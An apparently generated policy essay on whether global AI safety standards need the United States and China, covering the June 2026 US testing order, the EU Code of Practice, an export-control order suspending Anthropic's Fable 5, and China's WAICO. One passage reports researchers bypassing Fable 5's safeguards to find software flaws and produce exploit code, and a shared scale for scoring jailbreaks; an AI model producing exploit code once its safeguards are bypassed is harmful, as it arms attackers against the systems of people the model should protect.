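# Whether global AI safety standards require participation from all leading AI powers

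## What the dispute is about

A safety standard for advanced AI is a stated requirement for how developers test, secure, release or monitor their most capable systems. Governments and companies have written several since 2023, but none applies everywhere. The systems cross borders easily, because a company in one country can sell access to a model worldwide or publish it for anyone to download. Governments, laboratories and researchers therefore disagree about who has to take part before a standard can work worldwide. Most of the argument concerns the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable general-purpose models of the day, called "frontier models".

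The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about fairness. A good part of it also comes from people using the words "standard", "participation" and "leading power" in different senses.

### What a safety standard contains

Testing before release is the most familiar requirement. The current American version comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, federal agencies build a classified test of a model's ability in cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under one clause, that part of the order can't be read as authorizing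 mandatory licensing.

Other rules concern theft. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model and can retrain it to drop its safeguards. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a set of detailed commitments for companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI). Signatories promise to guard their weights against outside attackers and disloyal insiders until they either publish the weights or securely delete them. The commitment exempts any model less capable than at least one "open-weight" model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of who published it. If a Chinese company that never signed the Code puts a powerful open-weight model online, this commitment no longer requires signatories to guard their weaker models.

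Signatories also promise to report serious incidents to regulators. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, a first report is due within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates are due every four weeks until the company has resolved the problem, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. Arrangements between states are much looser. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other of AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for, or what each side would tell the other. In November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel and an exchange of testing methods as yet to come, according to The Straits Times'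 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In these agreements, "super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, whereas elsewhere the word superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability.

A limit on use restricts what people do with a model rather than the model itself. In the best-known case, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (mid-2026) called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the United States and China had reached. They may now have a broader one. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed a human must be involved before any major military operation begins, according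 to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Limits on development are the most restrictive standards, since they can stop a company from building a model at all. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a study for the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, Camp and Bachman (2025) describe a 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders called for a pause in training advanced systems so that shared safety measures could catch up. No such pause followed. The European Code contains a much milder limit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories are to proceed with development only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take corrective action and assess the risks again.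 Each company decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable, but it must do so in advance.

### Treaties, voluntary standards and norms

Any of these requirements can take a stronger or weaker legal form. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and the other parties can hold them to its terms. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. The United States and China have no comparable treaty on AI. Legislation is also binding, but only within a government's jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer their models on the European market, wherever they are based, but it places no duty on governments outside the EU.

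Companies or states choose whether to adopt a voluntary standard, but how free that choice is varies a good deal. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explained that regulators will presume that a company that signs and follows the voluntary European Code also complies with the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

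On paper, the American testing scheme has no such legal background. But in the same month as Trump's order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic. The Asia Society analysis reports a concern that even a voluntary review could lead to de facto licensing.

A norm is a shared expectation of conduct, and states or companies can follow one without any binding text. In Shenzhen the presidents of China, Russia and the United States reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted in 1985. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) carries the full text, which has four short points and no means of enforcement, in court or otherwise. Whatever force the formula has comes from repetition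 and from the embarrassment a state would face for dropping it. The Lima statement on AI and nuclear weapons is a norm of the same kind.

### Writing, signing and complying

The demand that China "take part" in a standard can mean that China should help write it, sign it, or comply with it. A diplomat may want Chinese officials to help draft the standard, while an engineer may want Chinese laboratories to secure their model weights, and either could happen without the other.

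A state can adopt a rule that others wrote, as China did with human control of nuclear weapons. In a 2022 joint document for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of these weapons. China had no part in writing that document. American officials publicly urged China and Russia to follow, and China accepted the same limit in a 2024 statement with the United States. It is hard to tell from outside whether a state keeps such a commitment, because no nuclear power lets outsiders inspect its command systems.

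A country that takes part in discussions of AI rules may still decline to sign them. According to Camp and Bachman, China attended a summit on military AI in February 2023 but didn't sign the declaration on the subject that the United States proposed that November, which 55 states endorsed. The Chinese delegation gave no detailed public reason. Camp and Bachman suggest that China may have wanted to keep its military options open. They also describe China's long-standing preference for rules made through the United Nations, which would be a reason to object even if China agreed with the declaration's contents.

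Governments can reach an agreement before anyone knows what compliance would require. Bessent presented the Shenzhen understanding on military AI as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Keeping humans "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that an officer approved the whole operation the week before.

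States make agreements on AI, but private companies train the models, a complication that nuclear weapons mostly lack. A government that signs a standard must still get its own developers to comply, and a developer can comply with a standard its government had no part in. The European Code is the obvious example. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of its safety chapter, according to their joint statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. When the Code appeared in July 2025, the American companies OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voiced support for it, as did the French company Mistral AI. Meta, also American, announced that it would not sign.

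CSET gave a reason to expect the AI Act to affect people well outside Europe. The Act's strictest rules apply to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Training on that scale costs so much that a company is unlikely to build a separate model for Europe. A user in Ohio may therefore get a model that its maker tested to European requirements, although the American government neither wrote nor signed them. But CSET also points out that companies can devise their own ways of satisfying the Act, and the more of them do so, the less the Code will serve as a common standard. The argument also does not apply to a developer that can do without European customers.

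### Who counts as a leading AI power

A leading AI power is a state whose companies can train models at or near the frontier. Whether a state qualifies depends on the measure used. The most common measures are the quality of its best models, the computing power within its borders, its access to advanced chips, and its supply of skilled researchers.

The United States does well on all four. China's best models are some months behind the American ones, and its universities educate a large share of the world's AI researchers. Its weak point is chips. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". He is not a neutral judge, but the gap matters because American policy limits which foreign chips China can buy. According to AsiaOne, the most advanced chip available to Chinese buyers under licence is the H200, a second-tier product of the American company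 Nvidia, and they have ordered few of them. China still makes every list because its companies have trained near-frontier models despite the shortage. Camp and Bachman call the two countries "the two leading AI superpowers", and few people would disagree.

Below those two, the ranking depends on what is measured. The European Union has Mistral AI, which trails the American leaders, and a market that foreign developers don't want to lose. That market gives the EU influence over how others build their models, but not the ability to build a frontier model. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading laboratories, but an American company owns it. Whether Britain has a frontier developer therefore depends on whether one counts where the researchers work or where the parent company is based. The United Arab Emirates is building very large data centres, mostly with American chips.

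The claim that "all leading AI powers" must join a standard has no fixed meaning until its author says which powers and which standard. Most people who make it mean at least the United States and China. If chips were the only test, Taiwan and the Netherlands would rank near the top, although neither trains frontier models. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits on them. A standard that restricted the supply of chips could hardly work without the Taiwanese and Dutch governments, but a standard for reporting accidents at AI laboratories could.

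### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort international conversations into tracks. In Track 1, officials with authority to speak for their governments talk to each other. The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, were Track 1, and so is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the two governments agreed on in September 2026.

Track 2 talks are unofficial meetings of academics, former officials, engineers and company staff, none of whom speak for a state. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run such a dialogue on AI and national security for years. It has produced, among other things, a glossary of AI terms, which helps because negotiating is harder when a word means different things in English and Chinese. Track 1.5 talks include both serving officials and outside experts.

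Nothing participants say in Track 1.5 or Track 2 meetings binds a government. Camp and Bachman see these meetings as preparation for official talks, or as a stopgap when official talks break down.

### The four positions

Supporters of an American standard argue that the United States is best placed to set the rules because it has the strongest developers. Their view fits a White House order on AI exports, which makes it American policy to extend the country's lead in AI and reduce the world's reliance on technology from American adversaries. Opponents reply that no single state, including the United States, has the right to write rules for a technology that affects everyone. Some want every leading AI power in the agreement, above all the United States and China. They think a standard fails if even one of them stays out, because a dangerous model can do harm far from the country that built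 it. Others would start with willing states, or let each state adopt similar safeguards for its own reasons, and bring in the rest later if they can.

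## The case for standards set by the United States

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated this view most bluntly. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese academics to join a discussion of AI risk on Capitol Hill. Bessent replied in a social-media post that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". He also objected to Sanders "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

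Bessent claimed that the world would be less safe under any rules but America's. This is a larger claim than saying that American rules would be good for American companies, which would be ordinary for a Treasury secretary to say.

### The official position

The post was consistent with more than a year of policy. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance promised that American AI would remain the "gold standard" and the United States the "partner of choice" for other countries, according to the Roll Call (2025) transcript. *'Deregulatory flavor'* (Stancy, 2025) reported his warning that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long term", and noted that the United States and Britain had declined to sign a summit text that 60 other countries signed. Vance was open to international rules, and asked for "international regulatory regimes"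 that would foster AI "rather than strangle it", in remarks reprinted by the US government's broadcaster, VOA, in *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*.

The administration set out its policy more fully in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page states the premise at the top: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". The plan's international section, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says that too many efforts by the UN, the G7 and other bodies have advocated burdensome regulations or vague "codes of conduct", or have come under the influence of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan still wants American diplomats to work within these bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". The government would also export the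 "full AI technology stack", meaning chips, models, software, applications and standards, to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance".

American officials were harsher at the United Nations. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said there in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, as Axios (2025) reported. In a statement to the UN committee on disarmament, the U.S. government called attempts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive". Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, was slightly more open to coordination in June 2026. He called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but said it was still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's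 *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

These statements don't all fit together. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, said in New Delhi that "the gold standard in AI is made in America", and later in the speech that the United States wanted to work with local technologies and languages "rather than imposing global standards". Both can be true if a "standard" is a product that everyone wants to buy. But Bessent was talking about safety, where a standard is a requirement that somebody has to meet. A country could fill its data centres with American chips and models without adopting any rules for testing them, so winning the market doesn't determine who sets the safety standard.

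### Why American rules might be safer

The argument for Bessent's claim begins with American jurisdiction over the leading AI companies. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, though critical of the administration, accepts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in advanced models. All three are subject to American law, Google DeepMind through its parent company. If dangerous abilities appear first in their models, a rule that binds these companies addresses the danger where it arises. The Action Plan makes a similar point, saying that the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon possess.

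Supporters also argue that its lead gives the United States bargaining power and time to repair weaknesses before a rival can exploit them. They distrust global negotiations because a government that censors its citizens might write censorship into a shared standard, drag out the talks to slow the United States, or sign and then cheat. They add that a single government can act within weeks, while nearly 200 may need that long to agree on an agenda.

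Standards set by the United States also have a practical advantage that the speeches mostly leave out, because some safety tests depend on secrets. According to the Asia Society analysis, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. They test whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon, so the testers have to know how such weapons work. It's hard to imagine any government giving that knowledge to an international committee, especially one that includes its rivals.

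The weakness in this case is that frontier development may not stay concentrated in the United States. A dangerous ability stays under American law only until someone in another country reproduces it, and the Center for American Progress also counts the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among frontier developers. Because Chinese models are some months behind, an American rule covers the place where a danger first appears but perhaps not the place where it later does harm.

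### How an American rule could travel

An American rule would therefore have to reach beyond American companies. The easiest way is for those companies to apply it everywhere. On 26 June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Customers in other countries also waited those 12 days, although their governments had no say. Kratsios said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and more than three quarters of them live outside the United States, so a decision in Washington about one company can affect many people abroad.

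A government with a big market can also require foreign companies to follow its rules to sell there, as the European Union does with the AI Act. The United States so far does not, because the June 2026 order sets no condition for selling or publishing a model there. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) gives the example of DoorDash, an American delivery company whose managers plan to keep sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and no American safety rule prevents this.

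The administration prefers to spread American standards through exports. Under the Action Plan, groups of companies propose packages of chips, models and software, and federal agencies help them close deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". Kratsios added offers of finance, including from the Export-Import Bank, and an industry-led initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The export contracts could include safety rules, but the plan does not list the security requirements, and buyers who dislike them can go elsewhere. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) pointed out that Chinese open models suit countries that want more control than a contract with an American provider would give them. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET, told Gioino that the Chinese models'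 main attractions were low cost and the freedom to adapt them. He also warned that Chinese officials seemed to be debating whether to deny foreigners access to their best models, which would make American suppliers more attractive.

Chips give Washington its strongest leverage. The Action Plan calls on allies to adopt American export controls and not to "backfill" them by selling rivals what American companies may not. Against allies that do so anyway, it proposes secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims control over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. It also suggests using features on the chips to verify their location. In principle, Washington could use this leverage to supply chips only to laboratories that test their models and guard their weights, but the plan uses it to keep computing power away from adversaries.

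Other governments may also resent the pressure. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, an analyst observed that the plan treats partners largely as "potential customers or as obstacles". Another Atlantic Council analysis noted that America's broad export controls limit its ability to sell the full stack. However the United States promoted its standard, it would be asking other countries to follow rules they had no part in writing. Some will accept that if American products are good enough, but they will have less reason to keep complying once a rival's products are as good.

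### The June 2026 order as a test case

The executive order of June 2026 is the closest thing the United States has to a national safety standard for frontier models, which makes it the natural candidate for export. Besides the classified hacking test and the government's voluntary early access, the order lets developers ask officials whether a model still under development counts as "covered" and help them choose the "trusted partners" who get a covered model before everyone else. A bank or power company on that list could use the model to search its own software for security holes before criminals had the same tool. The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which government and industry find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

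This design is sensible for its narrow purpose. The order includes no test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or could escape human control. A country that copied it would have a cybersecurity standard but would still need rules for other risks.

Developers can formally refuse to take part, but two think tanks on different sides of American politics doubt that this means much in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and the Center for American Progress called it "voluntary" in name only. Both were referring to the limited release of GPT-5.6 and the earlier export-control order that made Anthropic withdraw two models. This supports Bessent's argument in one respect, because a voluntary standard that companies dare not refuse does bind the leading laboratories.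 It also weakens the argument, because the standard depends on officials' discretion, which other countries can't copy the way they can copy a rule.

They also can't read the rule, because the administration announced in August that it had finished the voluntary framework but didn't publish it. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records included a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. Gioino reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and sent in edits, while Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, found that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Conner (2026),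 in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops a company from sharing its model with a foreign government, which directly affects allies.

Some of this secrecy has a good reason. The Asia Society analysis explains that publishing a threshold for dangerous hacking ability could reveal what American cyber forces can do and what they can defend against. A secret test may be very good at protecting the country that runs it, but it is flawed as a global standard because a laboratory in Paris or Seoul can't aim for a threshold it can't see.

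The American approach's main strength is speed. Trump signed the order on 2 June and gave the agencies 60 days to produce the framework, and they met the deadline. By contrast, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, a supporter of cooperation whom Sanders invited to speak, called the various summits and UN efforts "fragmented and not as effective as they should be", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He attributed this partly to the technology changing much faster than the rules.

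But a government acting alone can also reverse its policy without consulting others. Trump had earlier revoked Joe Biden's order on AI and a Biden-era rule on the worldwide spread of AI technology. The latter would have created an export-control category for model weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that without it, export-control law is a strained basis for restricting a model. The agencies are unsettled too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, has the federal government's largest pool of testing expertise. According to the Asia Society, the White House removed its new head after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the arrangement a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without clear rules. In August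 five Democratic senators asked the administration what standards it uses to judge a model a security risk, and which agencies decide. Foreign governments would need the same answers before they could adopt an American standard, but as of early November the framework was still secret.

### Writing rules with a rival

Bessent's supporters could accept most of this and still prefer an unfinished American standard to one that China helped to write. Vance spoke in Paris of regimes that had used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees governance through the UN as a chance to weaken American leadership. Both worries are reasonable where a standard deals with what a model may say or whom a camera may recognize, but they are less serious for the requirements that matter most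 at the frontier. It would be hard to write censorship into a rule about guarding model weights or a test of whether a model can break into a power grid, though a Chinese negotiator could delay or dilute either.

American standards are also political. Under the Action Plan, the Commerce Department is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's main guide to AI risk. A government that cares about those subjects could object to American standards on much the same grounds as Vance objects to Chinese ones.

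The worry about cheating is more serious. Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, advised American officials before a Trump–Xi summit to stay sceptical that guardrails would constrain China if nobody could verify or enforce them. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) pointed to China's slow start on farm purchases it had promised in May. The advice is sound, but it doesn't favour an American standard. If China signs an agreement and cheats, American laboratories are bound by a rule that Chinese ones ignore. They are in the same position from the first day if the United States writes the rule alone, because China never signs it. A unilateral rule does have the advantages that nobody has illusions about Chinese compliance and that Washington can drop it whenever it likes. Harding objects to agreements without verification, so his objection would be much weaker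 if inspectors could check compliance.

Bessent seems to distinguish between letting China write the standard and talking to China about safety. In May 2026, the month after his post, he said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

### What a lead buys

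Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). He may be right, but there is no period without an American lead to compare, because the United States was ahead when Chinese officials came to the first talks in Geneva in 2024 and still ahead in 2026. China also has its own reasons to want dangerous hacking tools kept from criminals.

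Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that a lead of just six days matters, because the United States could use a new model in that time to find and fix holes in its own systems, while China could use the same lead to attack through them. This is persuasive for cyber defence, and the June order provides a way to do it by giving early access to people who can make repairs.

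The argument works only if someone uses the time a lead provides to fix safety problems, and the administration's record on this is awkward. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Trump had been due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders. Trump said publicly that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". The May draft had given the government up to 90 days with a new model. The signed order gave it 30, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump never tied this cut specifically to the lead, but after citing the lead as his reason for postponing the broader order, he signed one that allowed a third of the time for the safety work the lead was supposed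 to make possible.

He may have overestimated the harm. A review delays the sale of a finished model, but the developer can keep training the next one. A longer review would do more harm to companies' revenue, and perhaps their customer base, than to the country's technical lead. It might even help preserve that lead, because rivals can't train their own models on an unreleased model's answers. American officials already complain about that kind of training, known as distillation.

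A government determined to stay ahead would, however, find it very hard to require laboratories to slow development. If a laboratory had to stop training until it understood its latest model better, each month of delay would shorten the lead by a month. The scientists on Sanders's panel thought this was the decisive problem. David Krueger of the University of Montreal estimated that laboratories could build AI far beyond human ability within five years at their current pace, and the panellists considered racing China to that point suicidal. If they're right that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, building it six months before China would offer no protection.

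The lead may not last. Harding cites analysts who say the United States has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks computing power. Harding wants Trump to keep the advantage and reject any agreement that weakens the existing controls on advanced chips, though that timeline could also be a reason to trade some of the advantage for safety commitments while it still has value.

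## The case against standards set by any single state

Kratsios's figures on users of American platforms suggest that most of the people an American safety standard would affect live abroad and can't vote in American elections. A Chinese standard would have the same problem.

Critics of single-state standards make three arguments. The first, about legitimacy, is that people who bear a risk should have a say in limiting it. UN advisers and developing countries make this argument most often. The second, about bias, is that a government will write rules that favour its own companies and security. Washington and Beijing each make this argument about the other. The third, about dependence, is that all other countries are exposed when the state in charge changes its policy, which worries some US allies.

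### Legitimacy

The first argument rests on what political theorists call the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have some part in making it. A model that helps criminals break into banks can hurt people in Nairobi as easily as people in San Francisco, so Kenyans have a claim to be heard on how its developer tests it.

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts whom Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in 2023, examined participation in seven international AI initiatives outside the UN for its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). These included the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Seven countries had joined all of the initiatives: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. 118 countries, mostly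 in the global South, had joined none.

These figures show which countries took part, but they show less about which countries were harmed by being left out. Several of the seven initiatives came from groups that most countries could never have joined, and nearly all were nonbinding statements of principle. A country left out of the Bletchley declaration lost only the chance to sign it. Exclusion would matter much more if the same few governments later wrote rules on which models the rest of the world may use.

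China has made legitimacy central to its AI diplomacy. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 declared that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or political system. It called for a greater voice for developing countries and for talks within the UN on an international body to govern AI. Many of the 13 points in China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 concern development, such as computing infrastructure, shared data, open-source software and training for poorer countries. The plan also proposes common methods for testing AI risks and supports the UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue. When the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

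Developing countries have taken similar positions without China's prompting, though often alongside it. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, called for AI governance that meets the needs of all countries and gives the UN a central role.

The principle behind this case is sound, but it supports less than its advocates sometimes suggest, because having a say is different from having a veto. A government could give foreigners some say without a treaty by publishing a draft standard and answering comments from abroad. The American framework doesn't allow even that, because foreigners can't read it. Governments also speak for their populations in these forums, and some have never consulted them. An unelected government's signature makes a standard more international, but not necessarily more legitimate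 in the sense the principle requires.

### Bias

A government can write a biased rule in good faith, because officials test for the dangers that worry them, using the staff and secret information they have. The tests under the American order of June 2026 are for hacking ability, which a country with many valuable computer networks would test for first.

A state's standards can also favor its own companies' business models. The leading American companies mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights private, while Chinese companies publish many of theirs. A rule that every developer must guard its weights would change little for the American companies, which want to guard them anyway, but it would end the Chinese companies' main way of winning users abroad. Chinese officials could sincerely regard such a rule as protectionism even if American officials sincerely believed in it.

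The 2023 Chinese initiative opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that covers American limits on chip sales. China is the main target of those limits, so it has an interest in calling them unfair. The American complaint that Chinese companies try to shape facial recognition standards is also self-interested, though it may be correct. Since August 2023, China's domestic rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", which few governments elsewhere would want in a safety standard.

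A rule can suit the government that wrote it and still be a good rule. Securing model weights keeps dangerous models from thieves, no matter whose sales it helps. Adding a second country to the drafting also does not remove bias. The United States and China could agree on a standard that suited both and kept everyone else from catching up, for example by setting safety requirements that only very large companies could afford. A company in Brazil or South Korea would have no reason to find that fairer than an American rule.

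### Dependence: the export-control order of June 2026

In January 2026 Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that his country was working with other democracies on AI to avoid being "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are giant cloud-computing companies, most of them American. Five months later, the American government acted in a way that illustrated his concern.

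On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for all its customers. Americans lost access as well because Anthropic had no reliable way to check people's nationality as they logged in.

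The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company then tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. If it is right, the order took Fable 5 away from users worldwide to prevent something that a Chinese model could still do.

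Foreign users had little reason to expect the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely isn't an export. Companies had relied widely on those opinions, which were still on the department's website. One of the order's two legal grounds was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but the restriction applied to every foreigner in every country, which Mayer Brown called "without precedent". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government didn't publish the order.

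Close allies got no exemption. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but Britain had no part in the decision, and British users lost access to the model along with everyone else.

Several accounts of how the models came back are wrong. One website reported that Fable 5 was available again, then retracted the story on 22 June in Tech Jacks Solutions' *[Withdrawn] Earlier Report That the Fable 5 API Had Been Restored* (2026). The first change came on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. This was two weeks after the original order, not one week as Mayer Brown reported. Anthropic could then restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

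The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after becoming unavailable. Mythos 5 had never been on general release, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to the wider group of partners, some of them abroad. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) was therefore wrong to report that both models were back for users worldwide on 1 July.

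Selected American organizations regained access to the version with fewer safeguards first, while foreign partners doing the same kind of defensive work waited. This order made sense from Washington's point of view, but foreign power companies also have weak spots in their systems, and their governments had no way to move those companies up the queue. The case supports both the argument from bias and the argument from dependence, because the state that controlled the supply protected its own networks first.

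Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a judge to strike down the order, partly on the ground that it exceeded the government's legal powers. Any effect on other governments' policies is harder to show. On 17 June, five days after the order, Chinese officials told a press conference that they were speeding up work on a new international AI organization, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). China had proposed the organization eleven months earlier, so although the timing suggests a reaction, the more cautious reading is that the order gave China a good example for an argument it was already making.

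The June episode is limited as evidence about safety standards, because foreign users depended on an American product at least as much as on an American rule. Even if the United States had signed a treaty on testing AI models the year before, it could have used its export-control law in the same way on 12 June unless the treaty forbade it. Protection against a supplier's government comes mainly from having a second supplier, or from open-weight models, which nobody can switch off remotely. But the second supplier may well be Chinese, and Beijing could restrict foreign access too, as Bresnick warned. Open-weight models also can't be recalled if they turn out to be dangerous.

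A shared standard could still reduce the part of the problem caused by unpredictability. Governments might agree in advance how serious a flaw must be before a model is pulled, how much notice users get, and who may keep access for defensive work. Anthropic has started developing something similar with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their common scale would score "jailbreaks", the techniques that get around a model's safeguards, on how much new ability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can find them. Anthropic hopes that this work and its collaboration with the government might become a template for global coordination. However, all four companies are American, so foreigners worried about one government's discretion would be relying on the same country's industry for a remedy.

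There was also a case for the order. The government thought it saw a danger and acted within days of the model's release, faster than any international committee would have. Even Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this decision had not followed a transparent process based on technical facts. It also thought that the decision was wrong, that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

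### China's organization

China offers the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the body it was hurrying to set up in June, as the alternative to rules from one country. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO has its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said its purpose was to promote international cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

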